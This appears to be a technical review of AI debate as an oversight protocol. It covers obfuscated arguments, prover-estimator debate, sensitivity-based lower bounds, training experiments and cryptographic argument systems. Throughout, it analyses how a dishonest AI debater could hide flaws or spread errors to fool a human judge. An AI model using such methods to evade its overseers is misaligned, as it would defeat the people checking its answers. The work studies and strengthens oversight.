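Taking a majority vote also makes safety depend on the evidence being independent. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. If all five rely on the same data and are therefore right or wrong together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. A debate about the majority vote can't correct this, because soundness only guarantees the right answer to the question being debated, which is now what most of the studies show. An unstable argument only prevents Alice from winning when there is no vote, but adding one can lead the judge to accept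 a false answer if the evidence is mistakenly believed to be independent.

Asking people about each piece of evidence separately can't establish that the pieces are independent either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that establishing independence takes some knowledge of how the evidence came about. For instance, somebody has to find out whether three newspaper reports all rely on one anonymous source. The debaters could argue about independence too, but the judge would then have to understand the probabilities involved.

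The July 2026 version no longer contains this theorem, and a small example shows why its old form fails. Suppose a claim has 100 necessary conditions, each backed by nine pieces of evidence. Bob says that one condition, chosen at random, fails because five of its nine pieces are wrong. He then gives each piece only a 1 in 180 chance of being wrong but still rejects the claim completely, so ρ is 180. Without the extra evidence, he had to give each condition a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and ρ was 100. Majority votes suppress independent errors, but a dishonest Bob can claim that the errors occur together. Extra evidence still helps when it supports the main claim directly, as with the drug studies, but not when the argument has many steps that must all be right.

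Human judges can share errors too. Another reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post imagined a judge who always finds gloomy-sounding claims improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can choose their tone. Bob can either predict the judge's biased answers, which may make his probabilities contradict one another, or stay consistent and disagree with the judge. Alice can score in both cases. Irving called this a big issue but thought some protocols may withstand certain kinds of bias.

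### Barnes's objection

Barnes commented under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the technical work impressed her. But she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down recursively. She also found the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading. The July 2026 version still has that title, though its abstract says the protocol mitigates the problem.

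She saw two reasons for hope. One is that the problem may rarely come up in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims or because an honest debater can usually find an argument that is both short and stable. She thought it was easy to find claims for which the debater could not. In an example of Christiano's, an AI system has learned to translate a language without ever seeing translations. It may translate a sentence correctly and still have no short argument for the translation that a person could follow. She acknowledged that such cases might be rare, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

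The other hope is for a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would be able to locate a flaw. In some long and delicate arguments, they could quickly say which branch contained a flaw if there were one, as mathematicians often can with a proposed lemma. In others, such as the search for factors, they couldn't. Such a protocol could safely accept some delicate arguments. Prover-estimator debate isn't designed to make this distinction.

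Irving agreed with her. He added that later experiments on supervising AI systems had been too weak to detect the problem. He hoped for more studies with human participants and for datasets designed to expose the problem.

Jacob Pfau, who worked with Irving on the safety case sketch, asked Barnes why she didn't consider the result a bigger change. He suggested that she might have already known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, in which case most other people should still update, or that she might think the Bob in the proof was too large for the result to matter. Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem and had never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. As far as she could see, the new protocol didn't solve the examples in the 2020 post.

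The theorem supports Barnes on this, since it deals with the strategy version of the problem but not the judging version, because honest arguments that need every step to be right still lose. When asked for an example of a claim without a stable argument, Barnes cited proofs and any other argument in which errors can add up. She also said that stability and compactness trade off against each other, and that what matters is how quickly the debate produces evidence about who is lying.

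Irving added that provability also matters. Without it, one could rewrite a question in terms of polynomials whose values at a huge number of points all bear on the answer. Those values would provide plenty of evidence for a majority vote, but Alice might have no feasible way to compute them.

How much the protocol helps therefore depends on how many important questions have arguments that are stable, compact and within Alice's knowledge, and nobody has measured this. Pfau suggested starting with a test in which the debaters see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and debate whether the book uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue from a sense of which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case. The 2026 correction makes Barnes's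 case somewhat stronger, because it removed the only general method for turning a delicate argument into a stable one.

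## How sensitivity to single errors limits what debate can settle

An argument that fails if any one of its steps is wrong loses in prover-estimator debate, even when every step is right. In October 2026, Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can efficiently fix this if the debaters can learn about the steps only by asking what the judge would say. They also designed a simpler protocol that handles the same questions as prover-estimator debate with near-optimal efficiency. That efficiency depends on the argument's fractional block sensitivity, which measures how thinly a liar can spread errors over the subclaims and still reach a false conclusion.

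### Two linear programs

Suppose Alice splits a claim into q subclaims and answers each one. A rule that everyone agreed on beforehand turns her answers into a verdict on the claim. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing her answers to exactly those subclaims would reverse the verdict.

If Alice's verdict is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them gives the true verdict. She is safest when many blocks could be the wrong one, so that each answer is probably right. Bob wants to spread his checks to have a good chance of hitting the wrong block, whichever it is. Each of them must solve a linear program, which means finding the largest or smallest possible sum under limits on other sums.

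| | Alice spreads errors | Bob spreads checks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | w_B ≥ 0 for each sensitive block B | t_i ≥ 0 for each subclaim i |
| Goal | Maximise Σ w_B over all blocks | Minimise Σ t_i over all subclaims |
| Constraint | For each subclaim i, Σ w_B over the blocks containing i is at most 1 | For each block B, Σ t_i over the subclaims in B is at least 1 |

The largest total Alice can reach is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. If block B is the wrong one with probability w_B/ρ, her verdict is always false, but each answer is wrong with probability at most 1/ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use ρ in their corrected definition of stability.

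By linear programming duality, Bob's smallest total is also ρ. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) notes that this equality holds for any collection of sets. If Bob disputes subclaim i with probability t_i/ρ, he hits every sensitive block with probability at least 1/ρ. He can't guarantee a better chance unless he knows something about the subclaims beyond Alice's answers.

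### Majorities and unanimous claims

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a modelling assumption, and says that 66 of them do. A majority is 50, so at least 17 of her 66 claims of support must be false to overturn her main claim. Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17. He gives the other 33 no weight, since mistakes there would only strengthen her case. Any 17 of the 66 then have a total weight of 1, and all 66 together have a weight of 66/17, or about 3.9. Alice can match this total by spreading her weight evenly over all the ways of choosing 17 papers from the 66. So ρ is 66/17, and Bob has at least a 26% chance of picking a false answer if her main claim is false.

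If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. If a claim needs all q subclaims to hold (the logical rule AND) and Alice says they all do, each subclaim is again a block by itself and ρ is q. No rule can give a ρ above q, because a weight of 1 on every subclaim always satisfies Bob's constraints.

ρ depends on Alice's answers as well as on the rule. Suppose Alice says that one of the q subclaims is false, and so the whole claim is too. Only a mistake about that subclaim could overturn her verdict, so ρ is 1 and Bob always disputes that subclaim. In the factoring debate, a debater who knows a factor can point to the half that contains it, which gives ρ = 1, while a debater who denies that there is a factor has ρ = 2 at every split.

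The word "fractional" distinguishes this measure from the older, ordinary block sensitivity. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, explain that the ordinary measure counts how many non-overlapping sensitive blocks one can find. The 66 papers contain at most three separate blocks of 17, with 15 papers left over, so the ordinary measure is 3. The fractional measure always lies between the ordinary measure and the number of papers Bob would have to confirm to be certain of the majority, which here is 50.

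Bob can give subclaims different weights. Suppose the claim also requires that the 99 papers came from an honest search of the literature. A mistake about the search alone overturns the claim, so that subclaim needs a weight of 1, and ρ rises to 1 + 66/17, or about 4.9. Bob should dispute the search 20.5% of the time and each of the 66 papers 1.2% of the time. His chance of catching a false claim is then at least 20.5%, whether Alice lied about the search or about 17 papers. If he chose evenly among the 67 subclaims, he would catch a lie about the search only 1.5% of the time. The robustness condition in *How to Avoid Debate* corresponds to equal weights.

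### The protocol

Before the debate, the designers set a limit ρ on sensitivity and a depth d.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers each one. She loses if the agreed rule doesn't turn these answers into the answer she has already given for the claim.
3. Bob solves his linear program. If the sensitivity is above the limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, choosing subclaim i with probability t_i divided by the sum of all the weights. They go back to step 2 with that subclaim.
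5. After d levels, the judge answers the question at the leaf. Alice wins if her answer matches.

A dishonest Bob could falsely object that an honest split is too sensitive, but the judge can use Alice's linear program to test the objection. Bob has to produce weighted blocks that meet the program's constraints and add up to more than the limit, which is impossible if Alice's split is within the limit. For example, if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, Bob can list the 50 and show that losing any one of them would overturn the majority.

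Alice can't get around the limit by exaggerating. Suppose exactly 50 papers support the assumption, so her claim is true, but she says 66 do. Sixteen of her 66 answers are false, and Bob picks a false one 24% of the time, almost as often as if the claim itself were false.

The rule must also be sound, meaning that correct answers to the subclaims always produce the correct verdict. Li and colleagues assume that a person can easily check this, so their protocol deals with false subclaims and relies on people to reject a step in which the subclaims don't support the claim. Bob's linear program adds a practical limit, because it has one constraint for each sensitive block, and q subclaims can form up to 2^q − 1 blocks. A formula gives the weights for a simple rule such as a majority, but for a complicated rule, listing every block is feasible only if q is small.

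Suppose Alice's current claim is false and her split passes both checks. Her wrong answers then form a sensitive block. Bob's linear program gives every sensitive block a weight of at least 1 and keeps the total weight at most ρ, so he picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice must then defend another false claim at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. With probability at least ρ^−d, she either fails a check or reaches a leaf with a wrong answer, and the judge contradicts her.

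Bob needs only the rule and Alice's answers. He doesn't need to know which answers are wrong or whether the original claim is false. The reasoning works for each question separately and against every Alice, so unlike prover-estimator debate, the protocol isn't limited to an average-case guarantee and its proof doesn't need a huge Bob.

An honest Alice always wins if she knows the answer to every subclaim she might have to defend and has a split within the limit at every level.

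### What three levels cost

If every claim in a tree splits into 99 subclaims and the tree has three levels, it has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. The table gives the values for different kinds of claim.

| What Alice says about each claim | ρ | ρ³ | Runs for a 95% chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most subclaims must hold, and 66 do | 3.9 | 58.5 | 174 |
| Most subclaims must hold, and 50 do | 50 | 125,000 | About 374,000 |
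| All subclaims must hold, and all do | 99 | 970,299 | About 2.9 million |

In the first row, the judge answers 174 questions and Alice writes about 52,000 answers, far fewer than the number of leaves. In the last row, the protocol does no better than guessing. With a budget of 10,000 runs and the same 95% target, Bob could check a five-level tree of two-thirds majorities with 9.5 billion leaves. If every step has to hold, he could check an argument with only about 3,300 leaves.

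Real arguments probably mix the two kinds of claim. For example, a majority of papers might support an assumption, while each paper depends on 20 steps that must all be right. The proof still works if the sensitivity differs between levels, and the chance of catching a lie is then at least one divided by the product of the sensitivities. Here that product is 66/17 × 20, or about 78. Requiring all 20 steps to be right lowers this guaranteed minimum by a factor of 20, while the majority lowers it by a factor of only about 4.

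These figures assume a judge who never makes a mistake. If the judge answers 1% of questions wrongly, an honest Alice loses at least one of the 174 runs 83% of the time, so a single loss no longer shows that she is dishonest. The developers would have to compare loss rates instead. In the majority example, an honest Alice loses 1% of runs and a dishonest one at least 2.7%. Telling these apart takes several hundred runs, far fewer than the billions of debates needed when one leaf in a million is false.

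The designers choose the limit on ρ. Raising it lets Alice use arguments that are more sensitive to single errors, but the increase compounds at each of the guarantee's d levels.

### Why other protocols can't avoid the cost

Perhaps Bob could do better than sample at random. To rule this out, Li and colleagues consider a checker that combines the judge with an honest Bob. The checker sees the whole tree of subclaims in advance and can talk to Alice for as long as it likes. It can put m questions to the judgement oracle, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. Suppose every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the checker is wrong with probability at most e, where e is less than one half. Then

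m ≥ (1 − 2e) · ρ^d

The proof is easiest to follow when every subclaim has to hold, so that ρ = q. It compares two worlds. In the first, all q^d leaves are true. The checker asks only m questions, so there is some leaf that it asks about with probability at most m/q^d. In the second world, that leaf is false, but everything else, including Alice's behavior, is the same. The top claim is now false, but the checker gets the same answers unless it asks about that leaf, so its probability of accepting the claim differs between the two worlds by at most m/q^d. To be right often enough in both, it must accept with probability at least 1 − e in the first and at most e in the second, a difference of at least 1 − 2e. Hence m is at least (1 − 2e) · q^d.

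With other rules, reversing one leaf may not be enough to change the conclusion, so the proof uses a group of leaves that together change it and that the checker rarely asks about. At the top split, Alice's linear program gives a mixture of sensitive blocks in which each subclaim appears at most 1/ρ of the time. A block from this mixture therefore receives, on average, at most 1/ρ of the checker's questions, so at least one block receives no more than that. Choosing a block in the same way under each of its subclaims, and continuing down the tree, gives a set of leaves that receives at most ρ^−d of the questions. Reversing all of these leaves reverses the conclusion. The rest of the proof is the same as before.

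Gilmer and colleagues had already shown that fractional sensitivity multiplies in this way when functions are nested, under fairly general conditions. Ordinary block sensitivity doesn't, although earlier papers had assumed it did. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a six-input function with a block sensitivity of 4. When copies of it are nested, the number of separate blocks grows about 4.5-fold per level in the long run. Multiplying the ordinary measure would therefore have underestimated the work a deep tree requires.

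A long conversation with Alice doesn't help the checker because, in the proof, she says the same things in both worlds, so the checker can't tell from her words which one is real. Aaronson, in *Quantum Certificate Complexity*, reports a similar finding by Raz and others, that extra rounds with a prover don't reduce the number of queries a verifier needs. *How to Avoid Debate* cites a similar 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. They showed that if a computation consults a random oracle many times and its result depends on every answer, a verifier with one prover has to check every answer.

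For an error of 5%, the bound is 0.9 · ρ^d queries. An argument with 20 levels, in which each claim rests on two subclaims that must both hold, needs at least 943,719 queries. For the three-level tree of two-thirds majorities, the bound is 53 queries if each claim that Alice rejects also has 66 of its 99 subclaims against it. The protocol used 174, so no other protocol could use fewer than about a third as many.

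### A hidden flaw without cryptography

Bob loses the factoring debate only if factoring is hard. The new lower bound doesn't depend on a hardness assumption. It counts questions to the oracle and allows unlimited computation between them, so it would hold even if P equalled NP.

The theorem is about a checker who doesn't know whether the conclusion is true. In an obfuscated argument, Bob knows the conclusion is false, but this helps him very little. Suppose he learns from a source outside the model, such as a primality test, that exactly one leaf is false, and that each leaf is equally likely to be the false one. Each time he asks about a leaf and finds it true, he rules out only that leaf. He knows a flaw exists but can't expect to find it without asking about many leaves, which is the search version of the problem for AND-like arguments.

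The October bound is compatible with the finding by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that a judge can settle even very complex debates by reading a few dozen bits. Their result assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob already knows where the error is. The October bound also includes the questions that Bob answers himself by predicting the judge, so it limits the combined work of Bob and the judge and still allows a debate that takes very little human time.

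The new results also quantify Barnes and Christiano's 2020 advice to trust only arguments in which a random search would find a flaw. Checking an argument is feasible if ρ^d is within the budget, even if q^d far exceeds it.

### What the black box leaves out

The lower bound treats each leaf as a separate fact that one can learn only by asking. Li and colleagues require all the leaf questions to be different, because if they were all the same, one answer would settle everything. But different questions can still be closely related, and the proof ignores this when it reverses a few answers and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if somebody forged the data in a drug trial, the hospital records and the trial registry might look wrong too, and Bob could check those instead of the forged data.

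Factoring shows how large the effect can be. The halving argument for the 896-bit number RSA-896 has about 2^448 leaves, each about whether a particular number divides RSA-896. A checker who treated these as unrelated facts would need around 10^134 queries. Weis could find the factors because divisibility follows rules that an algorithm can exploit, so the lower bound doesn't prove that the factoring debate is hard for Bob.

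The bound also applies only to ordinary computers. Aaronson proved that a quantum computer can check claimed answers of this kind using only about the square root of the number of queries an ordinary computer needs. If Bob had a quantum program that predicted the judge, he might be able to search a million leaves with about a thousand queries.

Another way past the bound is to use what Bob knows. In the model, he can check a claim high in the tree only by asking about the leaves below it. A real Bob might recognise a false lemma immediately. If he could do so at every level, he would reach a false leaf in d steps, however sensitive the argument was. Li and colleagues suggest that a future protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on what she can compute. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* attempts something of this kind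 by testing a copy of Alice on problems with planted solutions, but does not get this to work in general.

Bob can already use some of his knowledge without giving up the guarantee. At the start of each run, he could toss a coin to decide whether to sample with the protocol's weights or follow his own judgement. He would still catch a false claim with probability at least ρ^−d/2, and much more often if his judgement was good. An honest Alice would lose nothing, because she has no false answers for him to find.

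This doesn't help an honest Alice whose argument is over the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and she offers a proof with 30 steps, all of which must be right. She loses at the sensitivity check even if Bob could quickly verify every step. The check uses only the rule and her answers, so it treats this proof the same as 30 claims that neither debater can evaluate. Barnes had hoped for a protocol that could distinguish these cases, but the October protocol doesn't try to.

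Li and colleagues also consider no longer treating human judgement as a black box. The proof that IP = PSPACE uses the details of each step of an ordinary computation, but they think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgement in the same way. A weaker assumption about its structure might be enough. In *How to Avoid Debate*, a verifier needs only one query to the oracle if the oracle's answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial and the prover has limited computing power. The lower-bound proof needs Alice to be able to change one answer without changing the rest. She can't do that here, because two different polynomials of this kind differ at almost every point. Nobody has shown that people's judgements have a structure like this.

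## Whether training can find the honest strategy that the theorems say exists

Developers choose the rules and rewards of a debate, but training determines the debater's strategy. An efficient honest strategy is therefore useful to them only if training can find it, and a proof that the strategy exists doesn't show that training can.

### A Bob that nobody can build

The gap between proving that an honest strategy exists and finding it through training is widest in prover-estimator debate. The soundness proof constructs Bob's strategy by gradient descent, and each step needs the correct answers to Alice's subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the procedure "cannot be run", because obtaining those answers requires exponential computation. Anyone who had the answers could train Alice on them directly, without debate.

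Even when the Bob this procedure produces is a small circuit, finding that circuit may be as hard as finding the short program that prints a factor of RSA-2048.

The theorem implies that if Bob's network is large enough to represent the circuit in the proof, some setting of its weights gives a good reply to Alice. But it doesn't guarantee that training will reach that setting, or bound the number of debates it would take.

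The companion theorem about Alice's share of correct answers assumes that training has already reached an equilibrium. The 2026 correction lowered the guaranteed share from 1 − 4ε to 1 − 5ε. For an argument with sensitivity ρ = 4 and five levels, setting ε to 2% guarantees more than 90% correct answers. This guarantee requires each debater's payoff to be within about five millionths of a point of the best that debater could get, when the last round alone is worth up to a point. It also requires that provability and stability each fail on at most about one question in 200,000. Training must also have explored the honest strategy, because Alice has to have discovered that it gives her a higher payoff than her current one.

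In real training, Bob has to learn from his losses instead of from the correct answers. This may be enough, since he only has to fix the errors that Alice can exploit. In the factoring debate he needs hardly any training, because "the factor is equally likely to be in either half" is already a good estimate. But nobody has proved that learning from losses produces a Bob as good as the one in the proof.

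### One reply for each Alice, or one for all of them

The equilibrium in the companion theorem is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses a best reply to it. Alice must commit first because the proof builds Bob's strategy out of calls to hers, so hers must already be fixed.

Suppose a false claim rests on 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false. One Alice always lists the false subclaim first and says Bob's probability for the first subclaim is too high. Another Alice puts the false one in a random place that she doesn't know, and says his probability for the first subclaim is too low. Bob can't tell the two apart by reading their arguments. The table gives Alice's average gain from this one estimate.

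| | Bob gives each subclaim a 1% chance of being false | Bob is certain that the first subclaim is the false one |
|---|---|---|
| Alice always lists the false subclaim first | 0.99 | 0 |
| Alice puts the false subclaim in a random place | 0 | 0.99 |

A different Bob holds each Alice to zero. A Bob who compromises by giving the first subclaim about an even chance of being false loses about half a point against either Alice.

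If both debaters keep adapting to each other's latest strategy, they can cycle forever. Alice lists the flaw first, Bob learns to suspect the first subclaim, Alice starts placing the flaw at random, Bob spreads his suspicion evenly, and Alice goes back to listing the flaw first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Bob should then be close to his best response by the time Alice changes, so neither way of hiding the flaw will have given her a positive payoff. If her argument is provable and stable, honesty gives her a small positive payoff against any Bob, so it should win out.

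Li and colleagues get a stronger result for their protocol, because Bob's random sampling works whatever strategy Alice uses. In the example with 66 papers, he has the same 26% chance of picking a false answer whether Alice lists the false ones first, last or scattered. Twenty runs raise his chance of catching her to 99.7%. Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. It does not quite meet the definition, which requires a strategy to do at least as well as any alternative against every opponent, because a Bob who knew that Alice listed the false answers first could catch her in a single run. But once the debaters have repeated the protocol enough times, no alternative can improve on honest sampling by more than a small amount.

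Li and colleagues think dominant strategies make training easier, but they report no training experiments to test this. The question hardly matters for Bob, because nobody has to train him. When the rule for combining subclaims is simple enough, a developer can write his linear program and random draw as ordinary code.

Alice still has to learn to split claims within the sensitivity limit and to answer every subclaim she lists. With 99 subclaims per split and three levels, she must give 297 correct answers per debate. Having a dominant strategy doesn't make these answers easier to find. In the original PSPACE game, perfect play by the debater defending the truth also beats every opponent, but finding those moves can take exponential time.

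### Too many possible moves

A debater's possible moves are all the texts it could write. If each statement is 1,000 bits long, there are 2^1000 possible moves, and standard methods for learning a game need time in every round that grows with the number of moves. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies when learning is still feasible. It measures learning by regret, which is how much more a player would have scored by making the single best fixed move in every round. If both players in a zero-sum game keep their average regret low, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

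The analysis assumes that each player can call a best-reply oracle, a black box that takes the opponent's past moves and returns the move that would have scored best against them. An earlier lower bound shows that even with an exact oracle, an efficient player with N possible moves can have regret of order √N, which is about 3 × 10^150 when the moves are 1,000-bit statements. If the oracle adds random noise to the scores before picking the best move, regret over T rounds falls to order √(T log N). For 1,000-bit statements in a game scored from 0 to 1, average regret then falls to 0.1 after about 70,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

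The result is limited by its assumption that an oracle supplies the best replies. In the factoring debate under the naive rules, Bob's best reply is to steer toward the factor, so an oracle that supplied that reply would have to factor the number. The result applies when good replies are easy to find and the debaters only have to learn how to combine them.

*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) adds the assumption that only r of the N moves are any good, much as most strings of words aren't sentences. With the same noisy oracle, its algorithm achieves low regret of a stricter kind in a number of rounds that depends on r and not on N. For r = 100, reaching an average regret of 0.1 still takes roughly 460 million rounds, again ignoring constants. The paper also assumes that every good move beats every bad one no matter what the opponent does. Disputing the seventh subclaim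 is a good move only against an argument whose flaw is there, so this assumption doesn't cover hidden flaws.

### When the debaters don't know the judge

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that both of these models take the payoffs as fixed and assume that the equilibrium answer is correct. In the paper's own model, the debaters know a list of possible judges but not which one they face. In each round they get a question, Alice answers it, both sides argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The correct answer is the one that Alice could defend against anything Bob might say. Nobody ever tells the debaters what it was, so they can learn only from the verdicts. The debaters have unlimited computation, so any failure here is separate from the obfuscated arguments problem.

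The usual goal for each debater, to minimise the number of rounds it loses in the worst case, is too weak for Bob in this setting. In his worst case, Alice is right every time and he loses every round whatever he does, so all his strategies count as equally good, including agreeing with everything she says. In an example with one yes-or-no question, Alice has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and a weak argument for it. If Bob never objects, she never finds out, and the expected number of mistakes over T rounds is at least T/4.

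Lechner and colleagues propose that Bob minimise regret instead, counting only the rounds he lost but could have won. He then has to object to weak arguments, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5. In general, the debaters make at most as many mistakes as the sum of their regrets. Somebody loses every round, and Bob could always have beaten a wrong answer, so each wrong answer adds to one debater's regret. (Ordinary reinforcement learning would also discourage the agreeable Bob, because he would win more rounds by objecting.)

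**Opposed and cooperating debaters.** Even with this better goal, debaters who oppose each other can do worse than debaters who cooperate. One example is an endless series of numbered questions to which everyone knows the answer is no. For each question, Alice has two possible arguments. One convinces the judge whatever Bob replies, and the other fails if he objects, with no pattern to which is which. There is also one special question whose answer the debaters don't know, but the judge always decides it correctly, whatever they argue.

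Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they answer no to every numbered question and learn the answer to the special question from the first verdict on it. An opposed Alice cares about winning, and on a run of new numbered questions she has to guess which argument will work. She loses half of those rounds on average, and no strategy can improve on this worst case. An Alice who also answers the special question at random every time has the same worst case, so she also counts as optimal, even though she makes T/2 mistakes on average if the special question comes up in all T rounds.

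Lechner and colleagues describe this as a case where opposed debaters can't learn. Their proof supports a weaker conclusion, because an Alice who remembered the first verdict would have the same worst-case regret and make at most one mistake. Minimising worst-case regret therefore allows Alice to learn but doesn't guarantee that she will. The comparison also favours cooperation by assuming that both debaters want to find the right answer, and debate exists because developers can't assume this.

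The results on judging errors are harder to dismiss because they hold even when the debaters cooperate. Let d be the smallest number of mistakes that a deterministic pair can guarantee when the judge is always right. If the judge gets up to k rounds wrong, there are cases in which every pair makes a number of mistakes proportional to dk. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average in every case.

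For example, suppose the answer to a question is yes if one of 40 phrases persuades the judge, and no if none of them does. Each debate can test two phrases. With a perfect judge, the debaters can find the answer in 20 debates, and Alice makes ten mistakes if she alternates between yes and no until then. Now suppose the judge may fail to react to the right phrase up to five times. The debaters then have to test every phrase six times, which takes 120 debates, and Alice makes about 60 mistakes.

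In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the right answer after every round except the k with bad feedback, and its error rate can approach the rate of bad feedback. In debate with d = 10, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could leave the debaters wrong on the order of 10% of the time. Judge errors can also prevent the debaters from learning anything. In another example, a randomly chosen pair of arguments leads to the right verdict three times out of four, so the debaters can follow the majority of past verdicts and expect fewer than nine mistakes, however long they play. If the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of the rounds, each verdict is right exactly half the time.

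### An attempt to train the debaters

Guan and Hou ran what they describe as the first complete attempt to train prover-estimator debaters. They took the questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test whose passages are often several thousand words long. Alice and Bob both started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. At the end of each debate, a stronger commercial model stood in for the human judge, checking the last subclaim several times and taking a majority vote.

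Training followed the leader-and-follower recommendation and ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per sampled claim. Bob updated in every iteration and Alice in every fifth. Alice learned by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Bob learned by minimising the squared error between his probabilities and the stronger model's labels. These labels were a substitute for the correct answers, which real developers would lack on hard questions.

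Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy wavered around 0.6 with no upward trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Guan and Hou repeated the experiment with models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Bob's errors still fluctuated heavily, and Alice's reward hovered near zero. The largest run took four days for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though he could see the passage.

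Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their claim that the failure comes from a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, rather than from scale. Alice hardly changed during training, so she didn't reach a dishonest equilibrium or any other. Bob couldn't judge simple statements about a passage, and would have failed under almost any rules. They acknowledge that the models were small, the trees shallow and the rewards noisy, and that they never tested arguments with hidden flaws. Models of this size are also far weaker than the ones developers would want to supervise with debate.

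They plan to train Bob alone until his probabilities are accurate, then freeze him before letting Alice learn against him. This would distinguish failures caused by poor reading from those caused by poor incentives, but a frozen Bob can't adapt when Alice changes how she hides a flaw. They would therefore return to alternating updates afterwards, with many updates to Bob for each update to Alice, and test hidden flaws only once that training is stable.

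## Computational soundness: false proofs that exist but cannot be found

Training may fail to produce an honest Bob because a good strategy is too hard to find. Cryptographers use the same kind of difficulty to stop dishonest provers. They have built proof systems that allow enormous numbers of convincing proofs of false statements and are safe only because nobody can find one.

### Proofs and arguments

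Suppose Alice tells a colour-blind judge that two socks have different colours. The judge shows her one in each hand, puts both hands behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the socks, and asks her whether he did. If the colours differ, she always knows. If the socks are identical, she can only guess, however much computing power she has, so her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

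In an interactive proof, no prover can convince the judge of a false claim with more than some small probability, however much computation the prover uses. In 1988 Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau introduced argument systems, a weaker kind of system in which this limit applies only to provers with a stated amount of computation. A prover with unlimited time might convince the judge of a false claim every time.

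Cryptographers accept the weaker guarantee because it allows much shorter proofs. If a system must be sound against every prover, then for NP problems in general the prover must send nearly as much as an ordinary written proof, unless some widely believed conjectures are false. In an argument system, the prover can send far less.

### Collisions that nobody can write down

Argument systems can be built from the hash functions that servers use in refereed delegation. If a hash function has a 256-bit output, there are twice as many 257-bit inputs as outputs, so more than half of those inputs must share their output with another input. Two inputs with the same output are called a collision. The best general way to find one is to hash different inputs until two outputs match, which takes about 2^128 attempts. At a billion billion attempts per second, that would take about 11 trillion years.

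The idea that something exists but cannot be found is hard to define formally because, as Rogaway (2007) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, a short program with a collision built in always exists, just as some short program prints a factor of RSA-2048. Rogaway uses the hash function SHA-1 as an example. A program that prints a SHA-1 collision already existed in 2007, but nobody could write it until researchers found a collision in 2017.

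The usual definition avoids this by using a large family of functions, each with its own public key. Somebody draws a key K at random and gives it to the collision finder C, whose success rate is

Pr[C(K) outputs X and X′, with X ≠ X′ and H_K(X) = H_K(X′)]

The family is collision-resistant if every C with a feasible running time has a tiny success rate. A collision built into C for one key does not help it with the others.

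Rogaway objects that nobody drew SHA-1 at random from a family, and proposes changing the theorems instead. A typical theorem has the form "if an efficient attack on the protocol exists, then an efficient collision finder exists." For a single fixed function this is trivially true, because an efficient collision finder exists whether or not the attack does. Rogaway's version gives an explicit procedure that turns any attack on the protocol into a collision. Anyone who knows how to break the protocol can therefore find a collision, so the protocol is secure as long as nobody can find one.

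### Kilian's protocol

*A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments* (Kilian, 1992) uses hash functions to let a judge check a long proof while reading very little of it.

A judge who reads a few random lines of an ordinary proof will probably miss a single wrong line. Alice therefore has to rewrite her proof as a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), a longer string that the judge can test with random checks of a few places each. If the claim is false, every string she could write fails a large share of the possible checks, so nobody has to locate the wrong line in the original proof. The encoding typically uses low-degree polynomials, as arithmetisation does, which spread an error across many places in the string.

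Suppose each check reads three bits and misses a false claim at most half the time. The chance of missing it shrinks exponentially with the number of independent checks (ZKProof, 2020). After 40 checks, the judge has read 120 bits, and that chance is at most one in 1.1 trillion.

This works only if Alice can't change the string after she learns which bits the judge will read. The protocol therefore makes her commit to it first:

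1. The judge picks a hash function and tells Alice.
2. Alice writes the encoded proof, builds a hash tree over it and sends the root.
3. The judge tosses coins to choose the checks and sends her the results.
4. Alice sends the bits that the checks read, each with the hashes that connect it to the root.
5. The judge recomputes the root from each bit and its hashes, then runs the checks.

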